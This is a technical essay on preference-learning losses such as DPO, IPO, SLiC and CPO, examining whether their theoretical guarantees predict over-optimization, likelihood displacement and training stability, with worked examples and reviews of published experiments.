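# Do theoretical guarantees for preference-learning losses predict how training behaves?

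## Preference losses, their failures and the kinds of theorem offered for them

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a prompt and a label marking the better answer. The model writes no new answers during training. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model, through repeated sampling, to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removes the separate reward model and the sampling, leaving a single loss function that ordinary supervised training can minimise.

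Many variants followed, and the papers proposing them often contain theorems showing, for example, that the new loss is equivalent to reward learning, that training on it converges, or that the trained model cannot be much worse than the best one. Such a theorem can be correct and still be of little use to a developer trying to predict what a training run will do.

Offline preference training now tends to be one stage among several. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a single epoch of offline DPO after distillation. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used both offline and freshly sampled pairs for their 70-billion-parameter model, but only freshly sampled pairs for the 8-billion-parameter one. Other recipes, including the eight-stage one in *Rufus-Air* (2026), leave out offline preference training.

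### From answer pairs to a loss

The usual account of where the labels come from is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer is preferred with 73% probability when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes none of these probabilities, so the labels cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It describes raters who choose with some randomness, but not all current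 data arise that way. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, describes pairing an answer with a deliberately worse one, so the way the developers built the pair determines the label.

Given a reward, RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The reference model π_ref is the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y from the trained model π. It is zero when the two models agree and large when π often produces answers that were improbable under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the answers used to fit it, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

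DPO starts from the exact solution of this objective and turns it into a loss on pairs. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, define the margin as

m = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βm), and training minimises its average over the data. Before the first update, π equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. DPO uses β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of an answer y, called the "implicit reward". Then βm is the difference between the two answers' rewards, and the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood, with the language model replacing the reward model.

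The logistic function is one choice among many. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the whole family of losses as g(βm), where g is a convex function that slopes downward at zero. They take the candidates for g from binary classification, where each is a smooth or at least tractable substitute for counting mistakes. Here, a mistake is a pair in the wrong order. Three versions recur in the literature, including identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

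| Method | g(z), where z = βm | Margin with the lowest loss when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | None: a larger margin always lowers the loss |
| IPO (quadratic) | (z − 1)² | Exactly 10 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | Any margin of 10 or more |

The table omits the supervised term in the original SLiC method. Conventions for β also differ between papers. *BPO* (2024) writes the IPO loss as (m − 1/(2β))², which gives a target of 5 instead of the table's 10, so copying β from one paper into another paper's code can halve the target.

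### One loss value, two different models

All three losses depend on the trained model only through the margin, which is a difference, so they leave much about the model undetermined. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A beats B in every pair in the data, and β is 0.1.

| | A | B | C | Margin | DPO loss | KL from reference |
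|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model in which A gains | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | ln 3 | 0.640 | 0.10 |
| Model in which A collapses | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | ln 3 | 0.640 | 1.39 |

In the model where A gains, A's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and B's has halved, so the ratio of the two changes is 3. In the model where A collapses, A keeps 7.5% of its old probability and B keeps 2.5%, which also gives a ratio of 3. The margin is therefore ln 3 for both models, and their DPO loss is the same. Changing g still gives both models the same loss, 0.792 for the quadratic loss and 0.890 for the hinge loss. Yet A has become the most likely answer in the first model, while in the second it has lost nearly all its probability to an answer that nobody gave an opinion on.

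The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish the two models, since it is thirteen times larger for one than for the other. More data would also distinguish them. If the data included a pair in which A beats C, the DPO loss on that pair would be 0.673 for the model in which A gains and 0.923 for the other. The ambiguity arises because the loss is computed from differences and the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. For a language model, nearly all possible answers are missing from the data.

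More training on the same pairs does not necessarily remove it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a related case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Two raters disagree, so one pair ranks the first answer above the second and another pair reverses them, while a third answer never appears in the data. Splitting all probability evenly between the first two answers minimises the DPO loss, but giving all of it to the third also minimises the loss in the limit.

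Training does not necessarily reach every outcome that a loss permits. If the model were a table with three independent scores, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time the margin reached ln 3, the probabilities would be about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.18, close to the benign case. In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update that changes A's and B's scores also changes C's, and the loss alone no longer determines how the probabilities change.

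### What a developer would want predicted

Over-optimization means that true answer quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. The term comes from work on RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to measure "true" quality thousands of times, which was too expensive with human raters, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. They plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the curve d(a − b·log d) fitted well, with a and b estimated from the runs.

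Offline methods have no separate proxy to exploit, but they show the same rise and fall in performance. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the data set. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. In runs with a weak penalty, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge.

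Measuring over-optimization therefore takes a judge from outside the training run and checkpoints at many distances from the reference model. The run's own statistics are a poor substitute. In the Pythia experiments, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had a discernible relation to win rate among models of the same size. In a later test, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) also reported a weak relation for newer models, Qwen3 models trained at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between loss on held-out pairs and scores on eleven benchmarks, pooled over sizes, was only 0.14. The judges also have biases, and "true quality" in all these experiments is whatever the chosen judge rewards.

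Likelihood displacement is the collapse of A in the example, or a milder form of it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define it for a data set as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even though training has lowered the loss. The definition also applies to a single pair. Checking for it requires only the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred answers before and after training, not a judge.

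The same paper calls displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Both kinds occurred in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts, and moved partly to variants such as "yes". In other runs, the probability moved to words of opposite meaning. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer refusals when requests were unsafe, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

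Displacement alone does not show that training has failed. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio on preferred answers is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence. It starts at zero and can only fall as the model moves away from the reference, whether or not its answers improve. In their experiments, quality as measured by win rates at first rose as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only later. A condition that rules out displacement therefore does not necessarily ensure good answers.

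Training stability concerns how little the result depends on the random seed, β and the length of training, and whether quality holds as training continues. One measures it by repeating a run with different settings and comparing the spread of outcomes with the gain from training. The original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, whose experiments went up to 6 billion parameters, described the method as stable and as needing no significant tuning. In a 2026 sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, however, the best and worst combinations of learning rate and β for the 4-billion-parameter model were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations finished below the starting model. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the original paper compared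 DPO with reinforcement learning, which is notoriously hard to tune, and a method can be easier to tune than RLHF while still being sensitive to its settings. The sweep used one seed per setting, so it cannot separate the effect of the settings from luck.

β deserves particular suspicion as an experimental knob. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a language-model judge, after adjustment for answer length: 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at 0.10 and 6.6% at 0.80. It would be natural to put the decline down to a stronger penalty. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out, however, that β also multiplies the gradient of the loss. Under plain gradient descent, changing β at a fixed learning rate changes the speed of learning too. In the penalised objective a larger β always brings the optimum closer to the reference model.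 In finite training runs the paper finds something else: little movement at very small β, a peak, and then less movement again.

### Kinds of theorem, and what it would mean for one to predict

The theorems in this literature fall into five broad kinds. The table gives the main claim of each kind, without its assumptions, and the outcome a reader would expect it to bear on. "Coverage" means how well the answers in the data represent those a given model would produce.

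| Kind | Core of the result | Outcome concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The model with the lowest preference loss is also the best model under the KL-penalised objective, for a reward fitted to the same labels | Over-optimization, because the KL penalty seems to come with the equivalence |
| Finite target | The loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, so widening the margin further brings no gain | Over-optimization and drift from the reference model |
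| Convergence | After a stated number of updates, the loss or the model lies within a stated distance of an optimum | Stability |
| Coverage bound | The true reward lost against a comparison model is at most a certain expression, which shrinks with more data and grows with poorer coverage | Over-optimization |
| Displacement condition | If a stated inequality holds, the preferred answer loses probability, or keeps it | Likelihood displacement |

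The A/B/C example suggests where each kind of theorem has difficulty. Tang and colleagues prove the equivalence for every g in their family, but their result concerns the global minimum of the loss. Neither model in the example is at the DPO minimum, because A always beats B and the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows. A finite target limits the margin, but the two models have the same margin. They therefore have equal loss, so a proof that the loss converges cannot distinguish them. Coverage bounds account for the missing comparisons with C, but become very loose for any model that might put its probability on C. A displacement condition addresses A's probability directly, but it requires facts about the network that are not in the loss.

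A training run cannot refute a correct theorem. If the two seem to disagree, either one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold or the experimenters measured a different quantity from the one in the theorem. It is more useful to ask how well someone who knew only the theorem could have predicted the experiment's result.

In the least demanding sense, a theory predicts training if it gets the direction of an effect right. Tang and colleagues reasoned from the shape of each g at large margins that, at the same β, the quadratic loss should keep a model closer to its reference than the logistic loss does, and so should need a smaller β. Their 2024 summarisation experiments matched this prediction when the penalty was strong. The quadratic loss gave lower KL and did best at a β of about 1, compared with about 10 for most of the other losses. When the penalty was weak, the losses hardly differed.

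Choosing a method requires ranking the losses, which is harder than predicting how each one behaves. A loss can behave as its theory describes and still produce no better answers than its competitors once each is tuned to its own best settings. This happened in the same experiments, where all the losses reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference model, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of g.

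In the most demanding sense, predicting how training behaves means giving a number, such as how many points of win rate a run will lose, the KL divergence at which quality will peak, or how far a preferred answer's probability will drop. This has worked in at least one setting, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues settled on a formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment at n = 60,000, and the formula held. But they fitted the formula to measurements without proving it. The theorems that offer numbers mostly give upper bounds, which can be true but too loose to be useful. For example, if reward runs from 0 to 1, a guarantee that training loses at most 5 units of reward holds for every possible run.

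## The implicit-reward equivalence and its assumptions

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by proving an equivalence, so the same few lines of algebra produce both the method and its theorem. Going through them shows where each assumption enters.

### From the penalised objective to the loss

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written out as sums over all possible answers y, the RLHF objective is

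Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

To find the model π that maximises it, define a candidate π* by raising or lowering each reference probability according to the answer's reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

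Substituting this expression for r(y) into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. This result appeared in earlier work on reinforcement learning.

On its own the formula for the reward is of little practical use, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt and share the same Z, so β log Z cancels:

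P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with a trainable model π and find the π that makes the observed labels most probable. The negative log-likelihood of one label is then −log σ(βm), which is the DPO loss.

If raters choose A over B 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), the reward gap is ln 3, and the optimal model multiplies the reference odds of A against B by 3^(1/β). This factor is 3 at β = 1, 9 at β = 0.5 and 59,049 at β = 0.1. So even when every assumption holds, a small β turns a moderate preference among raters into a near-certain one in the model.

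### What the theorem covers

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model. They prove that, "under mild assumptions", every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for some model π. Writing the reward this way therefore rules out no reward that the Bradley–Terry model could use.

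Getting from there to the claim that DPO training produces the RLHF optimum takes four further assumptions:

- Raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.
- The data compare every answer with every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and often enough to reveal the preference probabilities.
- The network can represent π* (realizability). The theorem promises "some model", which need not be one that a given architecture can produce.
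- The optimiser reaches the exact minimum of the loss.

The equivalence depends less on the Bradley–Terry assumption than on the others. RLHF fits its reward model with the same likelihood that DPO uses, so both methods make the same error when the assumption fails. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time and with equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. DPO and RLHF would then both leave the reference model unchanged, even though the raters had a clear preference in every pair.

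### Answers that nobody compared

Missing comparisons matter more because the loss depends only on the margin, so adding the same number to both of a pair's log-probabilities doesn't change it. If that number is −5, each answer keeps 0.7% of its former probability, and the lost probability has to go to other answers.

In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues express this in linear algebra. Each combination of prompt and answer has its own coordinate. A labelled pair becomes a vector with +1 at the preferred answer, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix Q with one row per pair and one column per prompt-answer combination, and the loss depends on the model only through Q·(log π − log π_ref). Any change to log π that Q maps to zero therefore leaves the loss unchanged. These changes form the null space of Q, which is very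 large because Q has far more columns than rows.

Their proposition, adapted from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues, requires that some vector in the null space involve only answers from the data, and that every prompt have at least one answer outside the data. Under these conditions, one can move probability from the compared answers to an unseen one, from any minimum of the loss, and still be at a minimum.

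The earlier case of two contradictory labels, with a third answer missing from the data, illustrates this. If the reference model gives the two compared answers equal probability, the average loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Every model with probabilities (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) has that margin and the same loss, 0.693. These models range from (0.5, 0.5, 0) at ε = 0.5 towards (0, 0, 1) as ε shrinks, though (0, 0, 1) is a minimum only in the limit because the log-ratios are undefined at zero probability.

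One ordinary preference pair is enough to satisfy the null-space condition, since lowering the log-probabilities of both responses equally is a null-space change. The paper describes this condition as the harder one to satisfy and offers conflicting labels as a way to do it. DPO needs conflicting labels because the proposition applies only where the loss has a minimum, and the DPO loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO and SLiC have minima at finite margins, so for them the proposition also covers consistent labels.

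None of this contradicts the equivalence. Any model that gives every answer some probability is trivially the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward. The collapsed model in the earlier A/B/C example had probabilities 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. At β = 0.1, it is optimal for implicit rewards of −0.26, −0.37 and 0.16. A's reward is higher than B's, as the labels require, but C's is the highest although nobody ever judged it.

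A separate reward model also has to extrapolate to unseen answers. But RLHF samples from the language model during training, so its KL penalty applies to the answers the model currently generates, including ones missing from the data. Offline DPO computes its log-ratios only on the answers in the preference pairs.

To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues built a small artificial task shaped like a tree. A recurrent neural network makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, which gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track the probability of each. They trained the network on three demonstration sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of the three, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, often concentrating it on a few of them, and the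 trend was similar at each β. With IPO and SLiC, the two sequences in the pair could lose most of their probability. One DPO run at β = 0.1 seemed to keep much of the probability on the preferred sequence, but three repetitions gave noisy and differing results.

This is expected when a loss has many equally good solutions and small chance differences in training determine which one is reached. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so it does not show how much probability a language model trained on tens of thousands of pairs would misplace. The null-space argument does not show this either, because it identifies only which changes the loss permits, not which of them training will make.

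That depends on how the network generalises. In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues took trained Pythia models' answers to new prompts and tested how well length alone explained the implicit rewards the models gave them. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and more when the penalty kept models closer to the reference. So where the labels did not determine the reward, the smaller model relied more on length, a simple feature of the text.

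### A model that cannot represent the optimum

Realizability can fail even with unlimited data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study this case by letting the number of labels grow until the data reveal the true preference probabilities. DPO then selects, from the rewards that the network can express, the one that minimises

Σ n · KL(p ‖ q)

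Here n is the number of comparisons between two answers, p is the true preference probability, and q is the probability implied by the network. If the network can match every p, all the terms are zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs it fits well.

Their example has three answers, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a model with one adjustable parameter θ. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so raising the middle answer's probability always lowers the best answer's. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

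| Comparisons: best–middle, best–worst, middle–worst | Method | Probability of best, middle, worst | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.969 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the unbalanced data, 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, and the middle answer usually wins. The model can fit these comparisons only by raising θ, which also makes the best answer less likely. DPO therefore ranks the middle answer first and the best one last, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The labels are accurate, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the reference model gives every answer a one-in-three chance, so the limited model class is the only assumption that fails. Balancing the counts fixes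 the problem. Replacing the logistic loss with IPO's quadratic loss reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

Two-stage RLHF would do better with the same one-parameter model. It would first learn the rewards 2, 1 and 0 and then look for the best compromise, which to a first approximation is θ = −0.5, with an average reward of 1.20. This comparison assumes that the separate reward model is accurate. The size of the failure also depends on β. The table uses β = 1, and at β = 10 the same calculation shows the average reward falling only from 1 to 0.987. The paper's general theory relies on an approximation that is accurate when β is large, and in that case neither method moves the model far.

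The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each answer in the data, so training can fit the labels without changing the language model. A penalty confines the offsets to patterns that would leave the RLHF optimum roughly unchanged. In the unbalanced example, AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution.

Gopalan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported individually. When they trained and tested on separate parts of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gap between the methods was also large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the idea that restricting the model makes the problem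 worse.

These results do not establish that misspecification was the cause. An 8-billion-parameter network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, as the theory assumes. But it has far more parameters than there are training pairs, a fact the paper uses when it calculates the overhead of the offsets. Such a network can usually fit all its training labels, so it doesn't have to fit one pair worse to fit another better. Its problem is then closer to the one in the null-space argument, where there are too many solutions. The experiments did not measure which of the two problems the networks had.

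### A claimed hidden condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation contains a further assumption that nobody had noticed. Write δ for the log-odds log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)), so that the margin m is δ minus its value δ_ref in the reference model. If Δr is the reward gap, the RLHF optimum has

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

When the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, δ* can still be negative. For example, if δ_ref = −20, Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, then δ* is −10, so the optimal model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data.

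DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the preferred one. The gradient still favors the preferred answer, but its weight on each pair shrinks as the margin grows, which slows training. For a pair that starts at δ_ref = −20 with β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

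The theorem does not hold. To show that DPO and RLHF differ when δ* is negative, its proof starts from the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises slightly and the rejected answer's falls. This assumes that every rater gives the pair the same label. Under the Bradley–Terry model with Δr = 1, 27% of labels would favour the other answer. The expected loss is then 0.582 at the RLHF optimum, where βm = 1, and rises to 0.665 if βm increases to 2. So with labels in both directions, the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss whatever the sign of δ*.

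If the labels do all go one way, the proof's construction lowers the loss just as well when δ* is positive, because no step uses the sign. DPO and RLHF then differ whether δ* is positive or negative. Whether they agree depends on how the labels arise, not on the supposed hidden condition. The paper concedes in one appendix that the algebraic substitution behind DPO is valid for either sign, and notes in another that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected answer when δ* is negative.

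Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure describes the reference model and is hard to interpret. The standard deviation of δ_ref was about 47. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers usually have much lower log-probabilities, and a negative δ_ref may mean only that raters preferred the longer answer.

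Their remedy is constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards a larger δ. In the loss, this becomes a required margin:

−log σ(βm − γ(1/π_ref(y⁺) + 1/π_ref(y⁻)))

A large enough γ guarantees that the optimum favours the preferred answer in every pair. But the loss uses the reference model's probabilities in place of the unknown optimal model's, and the paper's bound on the resulting error holds only if γ is small. Even in the most favourable case, with reference probabilities of 1 and no reward differences, γ = 0.25 would need a β of at least 1.36. The experiments used γ = 0.25, and whole answers have probabilities far below 1, so the bound does not apply to the experiments. A stricter variant, E-CPOC, has a more complete equivalence proof, but the paper reports no experiments with it.

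CPO nonetheless scored higher than both DPO and SimPO, a method without a reference model, on two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%, though the 90% intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted scores were 26.6% for CPO, 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO.

In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They used the remaining pairs for preference training.

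| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-adjusted win rate | CPO, length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO was clearly more robust. During training, many pairs under DPO stayed in the region where the loss had improved but the rejected answer was still more likely, while most pairs under CPO left it. The theory predicted this pattern, but it is less clear that the pattern explains the win rates. A model fine-tuned on bad answers is a worse starting point for any method that penalises departure from it. A simpler fix, which removed the supposed fault directly by replacing negative values of δ_ref with zero, also reached only 23.9% with the original reference model, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Much of CPO's advantage must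 therefore come from some other effect of its margin.

### What the equivalence can predict

Under these assumptions, the equivalence predicts that the margin for each pair equals the raters' log-odds divided by β. Most preference data sets, however, have only one label per pair. The log-odds in the data are then infinite, and so is the predicted margin if the network can fit every label. In practice, training stops at a finite margin that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the architecture, none of which appear in the derivation. The equivalence also makes no prediction about unseen answers. Among models of the same size, implicit-reward accuracy, which measures how well a model fits the labels, did not track win rate.

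Optimisation matters even in an experiment that favours DPO. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. This let them measure reward and KL divergence directly across 22 runs of several methods. DPO achieved more reward at every KL than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They point out that both methods optimise the same objective. If both had reached its optimum, they would have achieved the same reward at each KL, so the equivalence could not have predicted DPO's lead.

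A good defence of the theorem is that its purpose was to derive a loss. Rafailov and colleagues write that their goal is "to derive a simple approach for policy optimization", and the theorem achieved that. It removed the sum over all answers and the sampling loop, and it produced the weight that makes training concentrate on pairs the implicit reward gets wrong. When they left the weight out, the model could degenerate. They also did not present the theorem as a guarantee against over-optimization. In their closing discussion, they ask how over-optimization would show up in DPO and whether a slight late drop in one of their own win-rate curves was a case of it.

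The defence applies better to the derivation than to how people describe the method. The DPO paper's claim of stability rests on its experiments, not on the theorem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the same algebra, describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model, and concludes that minimising the loss improves training stability. The algebra does not support that conclusion, because it identifies an optimum without describing how training would reach it.

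## Losses with a finite target, and the sweep that tested them

Most preference data sets have only one label per pair, which puts the DPO optimum at an infinite margin. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty then no longer constrains the model, however large β is. They propose IPO, whose quadratic loss has its minimum at a finite margin. Recent papers still introduce IPO with this argument, including *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). If this argument is right, IPO should keep a model closer to its reference than DPO does at the same β, and quality should degrade less as training continues.

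### How the penalty loses its hold

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, which maximises

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the trained model π, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the answers in the data, and p is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

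Log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, nearly six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, although it changes the result of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. Suppose A always beats B, so that the log-odds are infinite, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Dropping B entirely gives a KL divergence of ln 2, so the penalty is only 0.69β. The infinite reward outweighs that penalty at any finite β, so the optimal model never produces B, even if β is 1,000.

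This can happen even when raters disagree. If 80% of them prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Two-stage RLHF has the same infinite gap in theory. In practice developers regularise the reward model, so it doesn't fit the labels perfectly and its rewards stay finite. Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial to RLHF's robustness, and that DPO loses it by not using a reward model.

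They also note that early stopping can limit the damage. DPO approaches its infinite optimal margin slowly because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If the margin were a free parameter, gradient descent at β = 0.1 would take about 130 times as long to reach a margin of 50 as to reach 5. How much the infinite optimum matters therefore depends on how large a margin an ordinary run reaches, which the argument does not cover.

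### The target margin

IPO sets Ψ to the identity, so an answer's reward is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it beats an answer drawn from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward. The optimal margin between two answers is the difference between their rewards, divided by β.

To turn this into a loss on labelled pairs, Azar and colleagues count each pair twice. With the winner first, the margin m has a target of 1/β. With the loser first, the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

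½[(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is constant, so training pulls m towards 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. Under the other convention, the target of 10 gives a factor of about 22,000.

The next table compares the two optima when only two answers exist, β is 0.1 and IPO has its original form.

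| Share of labels favouring A | Optimal margin under DPO | Optimal margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100%, or a single label | Infinite | 5.0 |

If 80% of raters favour A but the data contain only one label, IPO overshoots by 2 and DPO by an infinite amount. The drawback is that IPO then has the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true reward gap and weakens it on pairs with a large one.

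A loss with a finite target can still move the policy far from where it started. In the two-answer case, a target margin of 5 turns an even split into 99.3% for A and 0.7% for the other answer. At β = 1, the target is 0.5 and A ends at 62%.

Unlike DPO, the objective also limits how far the optimum can be from the reference model. If the answers in the data come from the reference model, that model wins half the time against them and has zero KL divergence, so it scores 1/2 on the objective. The optimum must score at least 1/2, and its win rate can't exceed 1, so β · KL is at most 1/2. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is therefore at most 5.

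Weakening the penalty also never lowers the exact optimum's chance of winning, because a weaker penalty only allows more distance in exchange for more wins. So in theory, IPO's quality should not rise and then fall as β shrinks. If it does in an experiment, an assumption has failed or training has not reached the optimum.

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum, assuming the data and the reference model cover the same set of answers. Their appendix gives a counterexample in which one of three answers is missing from the data and infinitely many models minimise the loss. This is the null-space problem again, and a finite data set has missing answers for practically every prompt.

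### Tests with three and four answers

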